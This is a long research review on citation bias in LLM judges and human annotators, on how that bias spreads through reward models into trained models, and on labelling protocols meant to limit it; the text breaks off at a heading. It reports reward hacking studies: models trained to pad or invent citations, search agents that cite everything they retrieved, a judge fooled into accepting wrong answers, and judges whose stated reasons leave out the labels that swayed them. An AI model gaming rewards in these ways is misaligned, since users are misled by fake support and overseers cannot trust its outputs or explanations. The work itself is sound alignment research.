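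I don't think the studies' numbers conflict, because a judge that marks answers down for unwanted references would also score badly on Ye and colleagues' measure. The studies do differ on the direction of the effect, but their experiments are too different to settle much about it. Ye and colleagues inserted one fake authority at a time into answers on a wide mix of subjects. Feuer and colleagues added whole sets of real references to answers on a benchmark with many technical questions, where a user who wants working code has little use for references. Both versions of the judge's instructions that Feuer and colleagues print also call for concise answers, so a judge that called the references unnecessary may have been following those instructions.

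The studies also used different judges: Feuer and colleagues tested only GPT-4o mini, which Ye and colleagues did not include. Llama and Skywork differ so much on citation count that a result from one judge is weak evidence about another. It seems quite possible that many judges favor an answer with a single plausible reference but penalize one with many references. Establishing that would take an experiment that varies the number of references and keeps the judge and questions fixed.

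### Source labels that judges follow without mentioning them

GPT-4o mini gave the citations as its reason, but later work suggests that judges often follow a cue about an answer's source and then give other reasons for their choice. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judges on 100 pairs of answers to everyday factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair they added a sentence about each text, for example that a human expert wrote the first answer and an unknown source produced the second. They then swapped the labels and asked the judges again.

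Marioriyad and colleagues measured how much more often the judge picks the first text when it has the expert label than when the other text has it. If a judge picks the first text 59 times in 100 with the label and 41 times in 100 when the other text has it, the shift is 18 points. The sign of the shift shows whether the label helps or hurts a text, which a count of changed choices would not show. They also checked how often the judge's written explanation mentioned the label.

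On the factual questions, GPT-4o shifted 18 points towards "expert" over "unknown source", and 7 points towards "human author" over "unknown source". It never mentioned either label in its explanations. Dates had larger effects. When one text was labeled as being from 2025 and the other from 1950, GPT-4o shifted 30 points towards the newer one on factual questions, and Claude 3 Haiku shifted 71 points towards it on stories. Neither model mentioned the dates in its explanations. Labels for the author's gender produced shifts of at most 6 points, in no consistent direction, so the judges were not just reacting to any extra sentence in the prompt.

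The labels did appear in some judges' explanations. On factual questions, dates appeared in 57% of Qwen3 235B's explanations and 46% of Gemma 3 27B's, yet both judges' choices still shifted by more than 30 points. On stories, these figures fell to 5% and zero, although the shifts hardly changed. The author's ethnicity also appeared in 46% of Qwen's explanations on factual questions, where that label had almost no effect on its choices. A developer who relies on a judge's explanations to find bias could therefore misjudge which labels affect its choices.

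In *The Silent Judge*, Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani reported that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as judges, favored texts labeled as new over texts labeled as old. Both also ranked experts above other humans, humans above language models, and language models above unknown sources. The judges' explanations almost never mentioned the labels and instead cited the quality of the content.

Neither study tested citations. A label explicitly attributes the whole answer to an author, whereas a citation attributes one statement to a source. Some labels may also be relevant to the judgment. A judge that can't check the facts has some reason to trust an expert's answer more, just as a reader has some reason to trust an answer with sources. This reasoning doesn't apply to stories, where the label adds nothing to what the judge can already read. The samples are also small, so a shift of 6 or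 7 points reflects only a handful of pairs.

The preference for new texts suggests another explanation for Hou and colleagues' result on wrong years. A random past year can make a source look decades old, while a future year makes it look new. A judge that favored recent dates, regardless of whether they were correct, would therefore penalize wrong past years more than future ones. The regression on SciArena found no reliable effect of citation age on any judge, but most of the citations there date from after 2019, so it was unlikely to detect a penalty on very old sources.

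### Models that answer questions about cited claims

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) reports a much larger test of how models respond to citations. In its benchmark, AuthorityBench, a model responds to a claim rather than choosing between two answers, so the results bear on preference labels only indirectly. The design is useful because it varies whether the claim is true independently of whether the citation is real. Both true and false claims can come with a real citation or an invented one, and every claim also appears without a citation. The benchmark has 220,564 prompts on general knowledge, science, law and medicine, and another language model decides whether each response is factually wrong.

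Invented citations raised the error rate on true claims in all seven models. GPT 5.4 mini was wrong on 17.6% of true claims without a citation and on 37.3% with an invented one. The increase was largest for Llama 3.1 8B, at 22.3 percentage points, and smallest for DeepSeek V3.2, at 3.2. Real citations also raised this error rate in six of the seven.

Invented citations seem to have made at least three models readier to reject a claim, whether it was true or false. Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini made more errors on true claims that came with invented citations, but their error rates on false claims fell by 6.5 to 13.9 points. Khurana and colleagues present the extra errors on true claims as an effect of authority, but a model that trusted citations would accept more true claims and make fewer errors on them. Two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both kinds of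 claim, which neither suspicion nor trust explains neatly.

In Khurana and colleagues' results, Gemma 3 4B was wrong on 24% of true claims with invented citations and 42% of false claims without any citation. This contradicts their statement that true claims with invented citations produced the highest error rate in every model. The "real" citations for general knowledge are also a weak test, because the source dataset had none for that field and the researchers used citations from the other three fields instead.

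The journal's prestige and the apparent origin of the author's surname barely affected the error rates. If the same held for model judges, an answer would gain little from more scholarly-looking citations. But even if a journal's name doesn't affect how a model assesses a single claim, it might still affect which of two otherwise similar answers the model chooses. AuthorityBench doesn't include such choices.

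## How the bias reaches the reward model and the trained model

A judge who slightly favors answers with more citations changes only a few labels in every hundred, but training on those labels can change a model's behavior far more. A short calculation shows why, and roughly by how much.

### From the labels to the reward model

Suppose an annotator or model judge picks answer A over answer B with probability

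P(A beats B) = sigmoid(q(A) − q(B) + b × (c(A) − c(B)))

Here q stands for everything the judge values in an answer apart from its citations, c is a citation feature, such as the number of irrelevant citations in standard deviations, and b is the strength of the bias.

Over many labels, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) equals this probability for every pair, which happens if

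r = q + b × c

plus any constant for the question. The reward model therefore learns b along with quality.

This result assumes plenty of pairs and a reward model that can detect both quality and citations. If the model detects citations more easily than accuracy, and accurate answers tend to have more citations, it may use citations as a stand-in for accuracy and learn a coefficient larger than b.

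Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, produced this kind of bias in a reward model even though their judge didn't share it. They fine-tuned a Qwen model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI", and had GPT-4.1 rank its answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without the word higher 79% of the time. But because the better answers tended to contain the word, only the winning answer contained it in 41% of the resulting preference pairs, and only the losing answer did in 0.1%. A reward model trained on these pairs scored the version with "AI" higher in 77% of new pairs with similar content, by 0.61 points on average. A reward model could learn to reward citations in the same way from annotators who don't care about them, if thorough searches produce both better answers and more citations.

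### From the reward model to the trained model

Reinforcement learning usually tries to maximize

average reward − t × KL

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting model. It is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each answer. The KL coefficient t sets the price of moving away. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, aims at the same optimum.

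To find that optimum, write π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of answer y, and define

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / t) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(y) and putting the result into the objective turns it into t × log Z − t × KL(π, π*) for any trained model π. The first term is the same whatever π is. The second is never above zero, and reaches zero only when π equals π*. The best model for this objective therefore takes the starting model's answers and reweights each by exp(reward / t).

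For the two coffee answers, labels that favor B 55 to 45 give it a lead of 0.20 points. If the starting model writes A and B equally often and t is 1, the trained model writes B 55% of the time, matching the labels. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.1 in their DPO runs for *From Lists to Emojis* (2024). At that value, the formula raises the 55:45 odds to the tenth power, so the trained model writes B 88% of the time.

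For a feature that can take many values, suppose that c follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the starting model, independently of quality. The reweighting then multiplies two exponentials:

exp(−c² / 2) × exp(b × c / t) = constant × exp(−(c − b/t)² / 2)

The result is again a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, but its mean is now b/t. The same mean comes from maximizing reward minus KL penalty. Moving the mean by m standard deviations adds b × m to the reward and t × m² / 2 to the penalty, so the difference is largest at m = b/t.

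The Search Arena coefficient for irrelevant citations is b = 0.27, so with t = 0.1 the mean rises by 2.7 standard deviations. The typical answer after training would have more irrelevant citations than about 99.7% of answers had before, even though a lead of one standard deviation raised the chance that an annotator chose an answer by less than seven percentage points.

### What the calculation leaves out

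The shift of 2.7 is probably too high for most real training runs. The published coefficient seems likely to be per standard deviation of the difference between two answers. If so, b per standard deviation of a single answer is smaller by a factor of √2, and the shift is 1.9. One model's answers to one question also vary less than the answers of 13 models to thousands of questions. If they vary half as much, the shift in the original units falls to a quarter, because the model has fewer answers with many citations to reweight and each standard deviation of citations adds less reward.

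The normal distribution is also only an approximation, since citation counts can't fall below zero and an answer can fit only a limited number of citations. The formula would give an absurd shift of 27 standard deviations with a coefficient of 0.01, the starting value in Zhang and colleagues' runs of PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm). Real training also usually stops well short of the optimum.

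Independence matters more for interpreting a change in citations. If quality and the citation feature are jointly normal with covariance k, the feature's mean moves by (b + k)/t. A negative k can cancel the bias, for instance if padded answers are also less clear. A positive k raises the number of citations even when b is zero. Hahm and colleagues observed something like this when they sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. Their keyword appeared more often even under outside reward models that did not favor it, because the better answers happened to contain it. So a model may cite more after training even if the reward was not biased.

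If the features are independent, the formula also implies that quality improves as much as it would under an unbiased reward, so the only harm is the useless citations. In practice, though, citations take up space, and the relation between citations and support can change during training.

Before training, citation count may be a reasonable guide to how well an answer is supported. The coffee answer makes four claims. Among answers with zero to four citations, each additional citation probably supports another claim, so a judge who favors the higher count will mostly pick the better-supported answer. The reward model learns to give higher rewards to answers with more citations. Training then favors answers with eight or ten citations, which were rare in the preference data. Each citation beyond the fourth still adds about the same reward, even though all four claims already have support.

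In the original answers, a high citation count often came from a good search. Once the count itself earns reward, the model can also add citations without searching any better. Zhang and colleagues argue similarly that formatting is usually easier to change than the quality of an answer.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows that training against a model judge can raise the judge's approval without making answers more accurate. Zhou trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems, with step-by-step reasoning suppressed, and rewarded answers that a model judge accepted without seeing the correct solution. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. A stricter panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. The original judge already accepted far too many answers before training,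 so the result shows a poor measure getting worse. A citation count that predicted support before training would have more predictive value to lose.

### Experiments with links, lists and bold text

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues traced formatting biases from judges to reward models and then to trained models. For links, they built 200 pairs by removing the link from answers that had one, so the two answers in each pair differed only in the link. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a judge or reward model preferred the version with the link, counting ties as half.

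| Judge or reward model | Type | Preferred the link (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | prompted model judge | 87.3 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | model trained to compare answers | 84.8 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | model trained to write judgments | 75.0 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | Bradley-Terry reward model | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | Bradley-Terry reward model | 62.0 |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | score computed from a DPO model | 58.0 |
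| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | reward model with several attribute scores | 27.0 |

With 200 pairs, the standard error is at most 3.5 points, so Zephyr's preference is fairly uncertain, while the others are clear. ArmoRM's preference is as strong as Skywork's but in the opposite direction. A developer who swapped one reward model for another could reverse the incentive to include links without noticing.

These results apply only loosely to citations. A link may be a citation, but it may also be the website the user asked for, and removing that makes the answer worse. Favoring answers with a link also doesn't imply favoring answers with many. The larger Skywork judge that Hou and colleagues tested strongly penalized answers with more citations, although the smaller Skywork judge here favored answers with links.

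Zhang and colleagues switched to lists and bold text to test how many biased labels it takes to create a preference. They started from 71,600 preference pairs from the public UltraFeedback dataset and deleted those that contained these formats. They then added pairs in which the formatted version always won, and trained a Llama 3 8B reward model on the mixture. Without any added pairs, the model preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% with 0.14% biased pairs and 77.5% with 0.7%. The preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88% with 0.7% biased pairs.

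If that percentage refers to all 71,600 pairs, about 500 biased pairs were enough. Deleting both formats removes 57% of the pairs, so if the percentage refers to the pairs that remain, the number is closer to 200.

The experiment shows that a reward model can pick up a surface feature from very few examples, but its conditions were unusually favorable to the bias. Zhang and colleagues had deleted all other pairs with lists, so the added pairs were the model's only direct evidence about lists, and the list was preferred in all of them. In a normal dataset, a few hundred biased pairs would be outnumbered by thousands of others in which the more heavily cited answer sometimes loses. The win rates also don't measure the size of the score gap. A reward model that adds 0.01 points for every list could score the list higher in nearly every matched pair, but training at t = 0.1 would raise the odds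 of a list by only about 10%.

Zhang and colleagues then used these reward models to train language models. In the first set of runs, a Llama 3 8B model wrote five answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO training used those pairs. Every run increased the use of lists and bold text, and the reward models with injected bias increased it most. Picking only the best and worst answers discards the size of the score gap, so a tiny preference that decides between similar answers counts as much as a large one.

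Even the reward model trained without formatted pairs increased the use of both formats. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deleting such pairs isn't enough. The covariance k in the formula could explain part of the increase, if the answers that used lists were also better in other ways. This reward model's small remaining preference for bold text could also explain some of it.

In a second set of runs, they compared ordinary DPO on 60,000 prompts with a version that worked through three batches of 20,000, generating new answers from the updated model each time. After one batch, the model used the formats about as much as the one trained on all 60,000 at once, but after three it used them much more. The researchers attribute this to such methods continually exploring and exploiting the reward model's biases. Their procedure also replaced the reference model after each batch, so the KL penalty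 measured distance from a model that had already changed. Under the formula, each batch can add another shift of b/t.

PPO also led to more formatting than ordinary DPO. But its KL coefficient started at a tenth of the value used in the first DPO runs, which may account for some of the difference.

The later experiment by Hahm and colleagues gives stronger evidence that a bias can pass from preference data to the reward model and the trained model. PPO and DPO both raised the share of answers containing the word "AI" from 19% in the starting model to essentially 100%. Sampling 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward raised the share from 20% to 60%. When they made answers with and without the keyword equally good, its use didn't rise, which suggests that the link between keyword and quality caused the increase.

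The formula makes an effect of this size plausible. A score gap of 0.61 at t = 0.1 multiplies the odds of using the word by about 450, which would raise its use from 19% to 99% of answers. This is only a rough check with an assumed coefficient. The model was also built to link the keyword with quality, and the link between citations and quality may be much weaker.

### Rewards that count citations

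No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained the same language model with reward models that have different amounts of citation bias and compared the results. Such a comparison would directly test the calculation's prediction that the citation count rises roughly in proportion to b.

In the closest study, *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a hand-written reward. The reward was a weighted sum of citation count (1.0), legal jargon (0.7) and length (0.3), and it ignored whether the answer was correct. They standardized each feature against the starting model's answers and capped it at three standard deviations. They trained the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which rewards an answer for scoring above other answers to the same question.

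On 320 test questions, citations rose about elevenfold, from 0.056 to 0.609 per answer, and average length rose from 107 to 193 words. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the share of answers in the required format fell from 90% to 11%. Answers grew until they hit a limit of 256 tokens (word fragments), which often cut off the final line with "yes" or "no". On the 35 or so questions that the trained model did answer, its accuracy was 66%, compared with 56% before training, so there is no clear sign that it got worse at law.

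Citations did increase, but the increase can't be attributed to the citation term alone, because longer answers have more room for citations and Sahoo and Shenk tested only one set of weights. A second run without the citation term would have shown how much of the increase came from length. The experiment is also weak evidence about the formula's numbers, because a weight of 1.0 and a KL coefficient of 0.02 would imply a shift of 50 standard deviations, far beyond the point where the reward stopped counting, and because GRPO rescales rewards before using them.

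Sahoo and Shenk also checked whether the citations looked valid, for example whether a volume number was within the range of a known series of court reports. On a smaller test set, every case name they extracted from the trained model's answers passed. This check can't establish whether a case exists, so a model could have passed it even if its cases were all invented.

Developers of search agents, models that look up sources over many steps, have met similar problems with rewards meant to measure support. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes "citation hacking", in which an agent cites every document it retrieved to be sure of including the necessary ones. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, mention another trick, copying retrieved text word for word to maximize citation precision. In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), the researchers rewarded agents for supported statements.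 When they removed a check that the evidence was connected, the agents learned to find entities that satisfied isolated statements but had nothing to do with the final answer. None of these papers experimentally varies a bias towards citations itself, but they suggest that models often find the easiest way to satisfy a citation reward, even when its designers intended to reward support.

### Whether invented citations are a form of reward hacking

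A model without a search engine can produce a correctly formatted reference to a paper that doesn't exist. One explanation is that the model can't recall a real source and writes something plausible instead. Another is reward hacking. If judges reward citations without checking them, an invented citation gets the same reward as a real one, and training encourages both.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the second explanation in a preregistered study, publishing his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any answers. The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third ask for well-known sources, a third for obscure but real ones, and a third for sources that don't exist. Twelve models answered them without search: the 8B and 70B versions of Tülu 3 and the 13B version of OLMo 2, each at four stages of training.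 Naboulsi checked the citations against databases and with a model judge that could search the web. Both methods made errors, so differences between conditions are more reliable than the exact rates.

Each model received every question alone and with three different requests added. When the prompt contained only the question, 34% of answers from post-trained models had at least one invented citation. This rose to 74% when the prompt also asked for at least two academic citations. For base models, which have had only pretraining, the figure fell from 9% to under 1%, largely because they rarely cited anything.

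A longer answer has more room for invented citations, so another prompt asked for at least three substantial paragraphs and didn't mention sources. Post-trained models invented citations in 45% of their answers to this prompt, 28 percentage points less than when they were asked for citations, so the request for citations had an effect apart from length. The gap was 13 points under the original checking procedure, which accepted some invented citations as real.

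Naboulsi later added three models from the original plan and repeated the analysis. The result for post-trained models barely changed and was still a rise, from 35% to 75%. But the base version of Qwen2.5 72B, one of the added models, also rose, from 48% to 72%. So not all base models invent fewer citations when asked for some.

#### Which stage of training matters

The four training stages are the part of the study most relevant to preference data, because preference pairs are first used in DPO, after supervised fine-tuning. Tülu 3's last stage is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The table combines all four prompts. The third figure for each model is the number of answers with an invented citation divided by the number with any citation, which can be calculated from Naboulsi's published counts.

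| Model and measure (%) | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B: any citation | 21.3 | 61.5 | 79.8 | 80.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B: invented citation | 9.4 | 35.6 | 51.1 | 52.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B: invented, among citing answers | 44 | 57 | 63 | 65 |
| Tülu 3 70B: any citation | 18.7 | 66.6 | 84.1 | 84.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B: invented citation | 9.0 | 28.5 | 40.7 | 40.7 |
| Tülu 3 70B: invented, among citing answers | 48 | 42 | 48 | 48 |
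| OLMo 2 13B: any citation | 5.3 | 54.9 | 76.1 | 76.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B: invented citation | 3.3 | 34.1 | 49.4 | 48.9 |
| OLMo 2 13B: invented, among citing answers | 62 | 62 | 64 | 63 |

Between 60% and 68% of the total rise in invented citations occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preference pairs. This seriously weakens the claim that biased preference labels are the main cause. DPO accounts for nearly all of the rest, adding 12 to 16 points, and the final stage adds almost nothing.

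The third measure, the share of citing answers with at least one invented citation, hardly changed between the base and final versions of Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2. It rose clearly only in Tülu 3 8B, but the final version of that model also put more citations in each citing answer, which makes an invented one more likely. Post-training therefore seems mostly to have made the models cite more often, without making each citation much less reliable. However, the base models cite so rarely that their answers may not be comparable, particularly for OLMo 2, where only about 190 of 3,600 answers contain a citation.

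One would expect citing to increase during DPO if the preference labels favored citations, but also if they favored longer or more detailed answers, which happen to cite more. Naboulsi didn't examine the preference pairs used to train these models, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

#### The prediction that failed

Two analyses did not support Naboulsi's main prediction about training stages, which was that invented citations would increase most on questions about obscure but real sources. In the first, each training stage multiplied the odds of an invented citation by 2.4 on questions about well-known sources, and the multiplier for obscure ones was 1.09 times as large (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21). In the second, which used fifteen models, the ratio of the two multipliers was 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01). The second result is more informative because that analysis had an 83% chance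 of detecting an effect of the size he had planned for, compared with 73% for the first.

I think this is weaker evidence against reward hacking than it appears. A reward model that credits unchecked citations does so equally whether the real source is famous, obscure or nonexistent. The formula for r has no term for how hard a source is to find. A biased reward would therefore increase citations on every kind of question, which is roughly what happened. But imitating example answers with citations could produce the same broad increase, so the pattern doesn't favor either explanation.

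The effect of asking for citations is also ambiguous. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that tries to provide two academic citations without a search engine will often have to guess. Naboulsi acknowledges that this could explain the result without any reward hacking. The results of the fourth prompt, which told models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, fit this explanation well. Across all twelve models, that prompt cut the share of answers with an invented citation from 55% to 14% on questions without a real source, and from 29% to 8% on questions about obscure sources.

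A smaller experiment bears on whether invented citations simply reflect missing knowledge. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Tülu 3 8B to separate invented citations from real ones. Given one citation of each kind from questions it had not seen, the classifier ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. So the model's activations contain information that could help it avoid invented citations. Naboulsi stresses that this doesn't mean the model knows a citation is fake, since the classifier could be using some other property that invented citations share.

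#### A preference model that sees only citations

Naboulsi also examined whether a judge that looks only at citations would prefer post-trained answers. He trained a simple preference model on Tülu 3 answers using four features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the author names and the publication venues looked. He then tested it on 3,600 pairs of answers from the base and final versions of OLMo 2. The model chose the final version's answer in 86% of all pairs and in 79% of pairs whose citation counts differed by at most one.

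That second comparison still includes many pairs with one citation against none. When the citation counts were equal, the preference almost disappeared, at 52%, and 856 of those 904 pairs were ties. The preference model was therefore responding almost entirely to the number of citations. Plausible names and journals added very little, although a modest effect could have gone unnoticed with so few decided pairs.

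A more basic weakness of this result is that Naboulsi never states what labels the preference model learned from. He says only that it used 14,400 Tülu 3 answers, of which 7,200 came from post-trained models. The even split suggests that the post-trained answers were automatically labeled as better, with no human or model judging them. If so, the model preferred post-trained answers because it was trained to, and the 86% shows only that citations make such answers easy to recognize in another family of models. This isn't surprising, since OLMo 2 cites something in 5% of its answers before post-training and 76% after. Always picking the answer with more citations, and flipping a coin when the counts are equal, could score up to 87% on the same pairs.

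Naboulsi is still right that rewarding citation count would favor the models that invent more citations, because those models also cite more. But the preference model doesn't show that real preference labels favor responses with more citations. The Search Arena votes are better evidence of that because people cast them.

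## Setting up the labelling task

A developer who collects new preference pairs can keep some citation bias out of the labels by choosing what annotators see and which questions they must answer before they pick a winner. Every safeguard takes time or money, and none removes the bias completely. There is little direct evidence of how well each one works, because published protocols usually differ in several ways at once.

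### Deciding what the citations are for

The instructions should say what citations should do for the reader, because a list of sources can suit one purpose and not another. Someone who asks about coffee and diabetes presumably wants to check the answer's claims, so five links about roasting and prices are worthless. Someone who asks for recent papers on a method wants the papers themselves, so a longer list of relevant ones is a better answer. SciArena receives both kinds of request. Hou and colleagues list paper finding among its six question types, alongside conceptual explanation and questions about methodology.

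If the instructions don't specify a purpose, annotators have to choose one, and they may not all choose the same one. Using a single rule for every question takes little effort but gives some questions the wrong label. For example, "Prefer the shorter reference list when both answers support their claims" would suit the coffee question but penalize a good reading list. Separate rules require someone to sort the questions first, which a language model can probably do. Miroyan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort Search Arena prompts into nine types of request, and it agreed well with human labels on 150 test prompts (Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.81). One type was text processing, where there may be nothing to cite. Answers to these requests still had 4.2 citations on average, compared with 5.7 for factual lookups.

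### Writing the criteria

Annotators need definitions of support, relevance and coverage. A citation is relevant if its source has anything to do with the claim, even if the source doesn't support it. Coverage is the share of claims with a supporting source, counting only claims that need one. Both coffee answers cite a supporting source for each of their four claims, but five of B's nine citations are irrelevant.

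Two early projects defined support differently. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. Its annotators counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) trained GopherCite, a DeepMind model that backs its answers with word-for-word quotes. Its stricter instructions required the evidence to convince annotators that the whole answer was true. An answer they knew to be false did not count as supported, regardless of the quote.

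GopherCite's rule mixes support with truth. If a website claims that coffee cures diabetes and an answer repeats this with a correct citation, the source backs the claim, but an informed annotator would have to mark the answer as unsupported. The developer then can't tell whether the model misrepresented a good source or relied on a bad one. A separate question about accuracy avoids the problem. WebGPT's annotators also rated the trustworthiness of sources separately, although Nakano and colleagues say that deciding how to rate it took difficult judgment calls that they don't expect everyone to agree with.

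The instructions should also settle some common borderline cases:

- A claim that goes slightly beyond its source counts as partly supported. Without this option, annotators have to choose between two wrong answers.
- Common knowledge needs no citation. Otherwise, an answer can look better by citing the obvious.
- Citing one source for several claims is fine. Without this rule, annotators may penalize the repetition, as SciArena's seem to have done.
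- A page that doesn't open counts as unchecked, not as unsupported.

Each extra category takes time to apply and gives annotators more to disagree about, so a developer with a small budget might keep only the partial-support and unchecked options.

Even with definitions, an annotator doesn't know how to weigh one criterion against another. Nakano and colleagues gave a rough order of priority: unsupported information, whether the answer dealt with the core question, other helpful information, coherence and citation errors, and the amount of irrelevant information. The two coffee answers differ only near the bottom of this order, so an annotator who followed it would favor A slightly. Hou and colleagues gave their model judges a prompt from SciArena that lists relevance, accuracy, clarity and appropriate use of citations without defining or ranking them.

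Experts need guidance too. Hou and colleagues warn that even they are not immune to "lazy or heuristic assessments of citation quality", and recommend clear rubrics for citations. If the rubric explains how to check a citation and leaves the scientific judgment to the specialist, it doesn't conflict with the common view that data collectors shouldn't tell specialists how to judge answers in their own field.

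### Choosing what annotators see

Hiding the citations stops them from influencing the vote directly. Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without web search, in Text Arena, a general-purpose site where voters don't expect a model to search. They disabled inline citations for the search version "to avoid vote bias". Of 544 contests between the two versions, the search version won 143, the version without search won 156, and 245 were ties. Voters still preferred the search version on factual lookups, which Miroyan and colleagues attribute to its precise figures, dates and names, so some benefits of search remain visible without citations. The experiment doesn't measure how much bias the hidden citations would have caused, because no voters saw the same pairs with citations.

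Nakano and colleagues also removed citations when they compared WebGPT's answers with top-voted answers from Reddit, which rarely have any. They hired new contractors, gave them short instructions and asked them to use a search engine to check claims that weren't obvious. These contractors preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues still trusted their comparisons of answers with citations more, partly because facts are hard to check without citations, even with a search engine. Removing citations also didn't hide which answer was which, since WebGPT and Reddit users write in different styles.

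Annotators need to see the citations to judge whether they support the text, so hiding them only makes sense for a label about the text itself. A developer could collect and save that label first, then reveal the citations for a separate judgment of support. This would keep the citations from influencing the first label, but annotators would have to go through each pair twice.

An easier measure is to show all citations in one format. Arena tested this by randomly showing answers either in the provider's own citation style or in a common one, partly because a distinctive style can reveal which company's model wrote the answer. In an analysis of about 7,000 early votes, the coefficient for the common style was 0.044, enough to raise an answer's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to about 51%. The effect was statistically significant overall but didn't significantly change the rankings,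 and the difference for each model was within the margin of error. A common style is still worth using for anonymity, but it leaves the number of citations visible. In the same votes, citation count still significantly predicted which answer won after Arena controlled for answer length and types of source.

WebGPT and GopherCite showed annotators the passages the model quoted as evidence. Checking a short passage is much faster than searching a whole page. GopherCite could also restrict its output to exact quotes from the source, which rules out invented ones. The weakness is that the model chooses the passage. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure rewards a model for picking references that annotators will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the overall evidence. For example, an accurate quote from the introduction of a review could suggest that coffee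 prevents diabetes when the review concludes that the evidence is weak. Menick and colleagues found that GopherCite sometimes chose misleading evidence even from authoritative sources.

Letting annotators open the full page reduces this problem but takes much longer. A reasonable compromise is to show the passage with its surrounding text and a link to the page, and require annotators to open the page for a random sample of citations. Hou and colleagues suggest reading tools that pick out the key passages. A tool independent of the model that wrote the answer would help, because training would then give the model less opportunity to influence what annotators read.

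### Asking about support before preference

WebGPT's annotators first read one answer and its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked how well each claim was supported and how relevant it was. After doing the same for the other answer, they compared the two on unsupported and irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence, and finally said which was more useful overall. GopherCite's annotators filled in a shorter form, marking whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether its evidence supported it, and then choosing the answer they preferred.

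Later datasets have mostly relied on a single choice between two answers. Like Search Arena, Zhao and colleagues' SciArena has one vote per pair, and Hou and colleagues used one overall preference per pair from ResearchQA. In both scientific datasets, annotators could open the sources, but access alone doesn't lead people to judge whether the sources support an answer before they form an opinion of the whole answer.

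The longer form is slow to complete. A WebGPT comparison took about 10 minutes on average, so the project's 21,548 comparisons represent roughly 3,600 hours of work. To limit the burden, Nakano and colleagues required the full procedure only 10% of the time and just the final rating otherwise. Towards the end of the project, they also required the ratings for unsupported information and coherence every time. Many of the final ratings may therefore have come from annotators who skipped some of the support questions.

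WebGPT's annotators agreed with one another 73% of the time, about the same as InstructGPT's contractors and less than the 82% reported for SciArena. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different questions and WebGPT counted half an agreement when one annotator called a tie and another picked a winner. High agreement is also a poor goal by itself. If all annotators chose the answer with more citations, they would agree perfectly whenever the counts differed.

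Nakano and colleagues used only the final rating in training. They tried having the reward model predict some of the other ratings too, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy on comparisons it hadn't seen. This is weak evidence against collecting the other ratings, because accuracy here meant predicting the final rating. A reward model could get better at recognizing support without getting better at predicting the final rating. GopherCite's reward model learned to predict the plausibility and support judgments alongside preferences.

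Indirect evidence suggests that asking separate questions reduces superficial biases. In the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 scored each answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the average score determined the preference. Zhang and colleagues found less format bias in UltraFeedback than in datasets labelled with one general judgment. Preferred answers were 13% longer than rejected ones in UltraFeedback, compared with 20% in human votes from Chatbot Arena and 36% in data from the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4 judged answers overall.

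Zhang and colleagues say only that the separate scores may explain the difference, and the datasets also differ in their questions and models. Links, the format closest to citations, don't follow the pattern. In UltraFeedback, 3.2% of preferred answers and 2.3% of rejected ones contained a link, a wider gap than in the AlpacaEval data (1.6% and 1.3%). Separate scores may reduce length bias but do little about citation bias, especially if none of them rates how well claims are supported.

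A developer who collects separate scores must decide how to turn them into a label. Averaging the scores, as UltraFeedback does, makes the weights explicit and avoids asking annotators for an overall choice, which many links could sway. But fixed weights will be wrong for some questions, and an overall choice lets an annotator decide that one serious error outweighs everything else. Collecting both the scores and an overall choice takes only a few seconds more, and pairs where the average and the choice disagree are good candidates for review.

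### Recording whether annotators opened the sources

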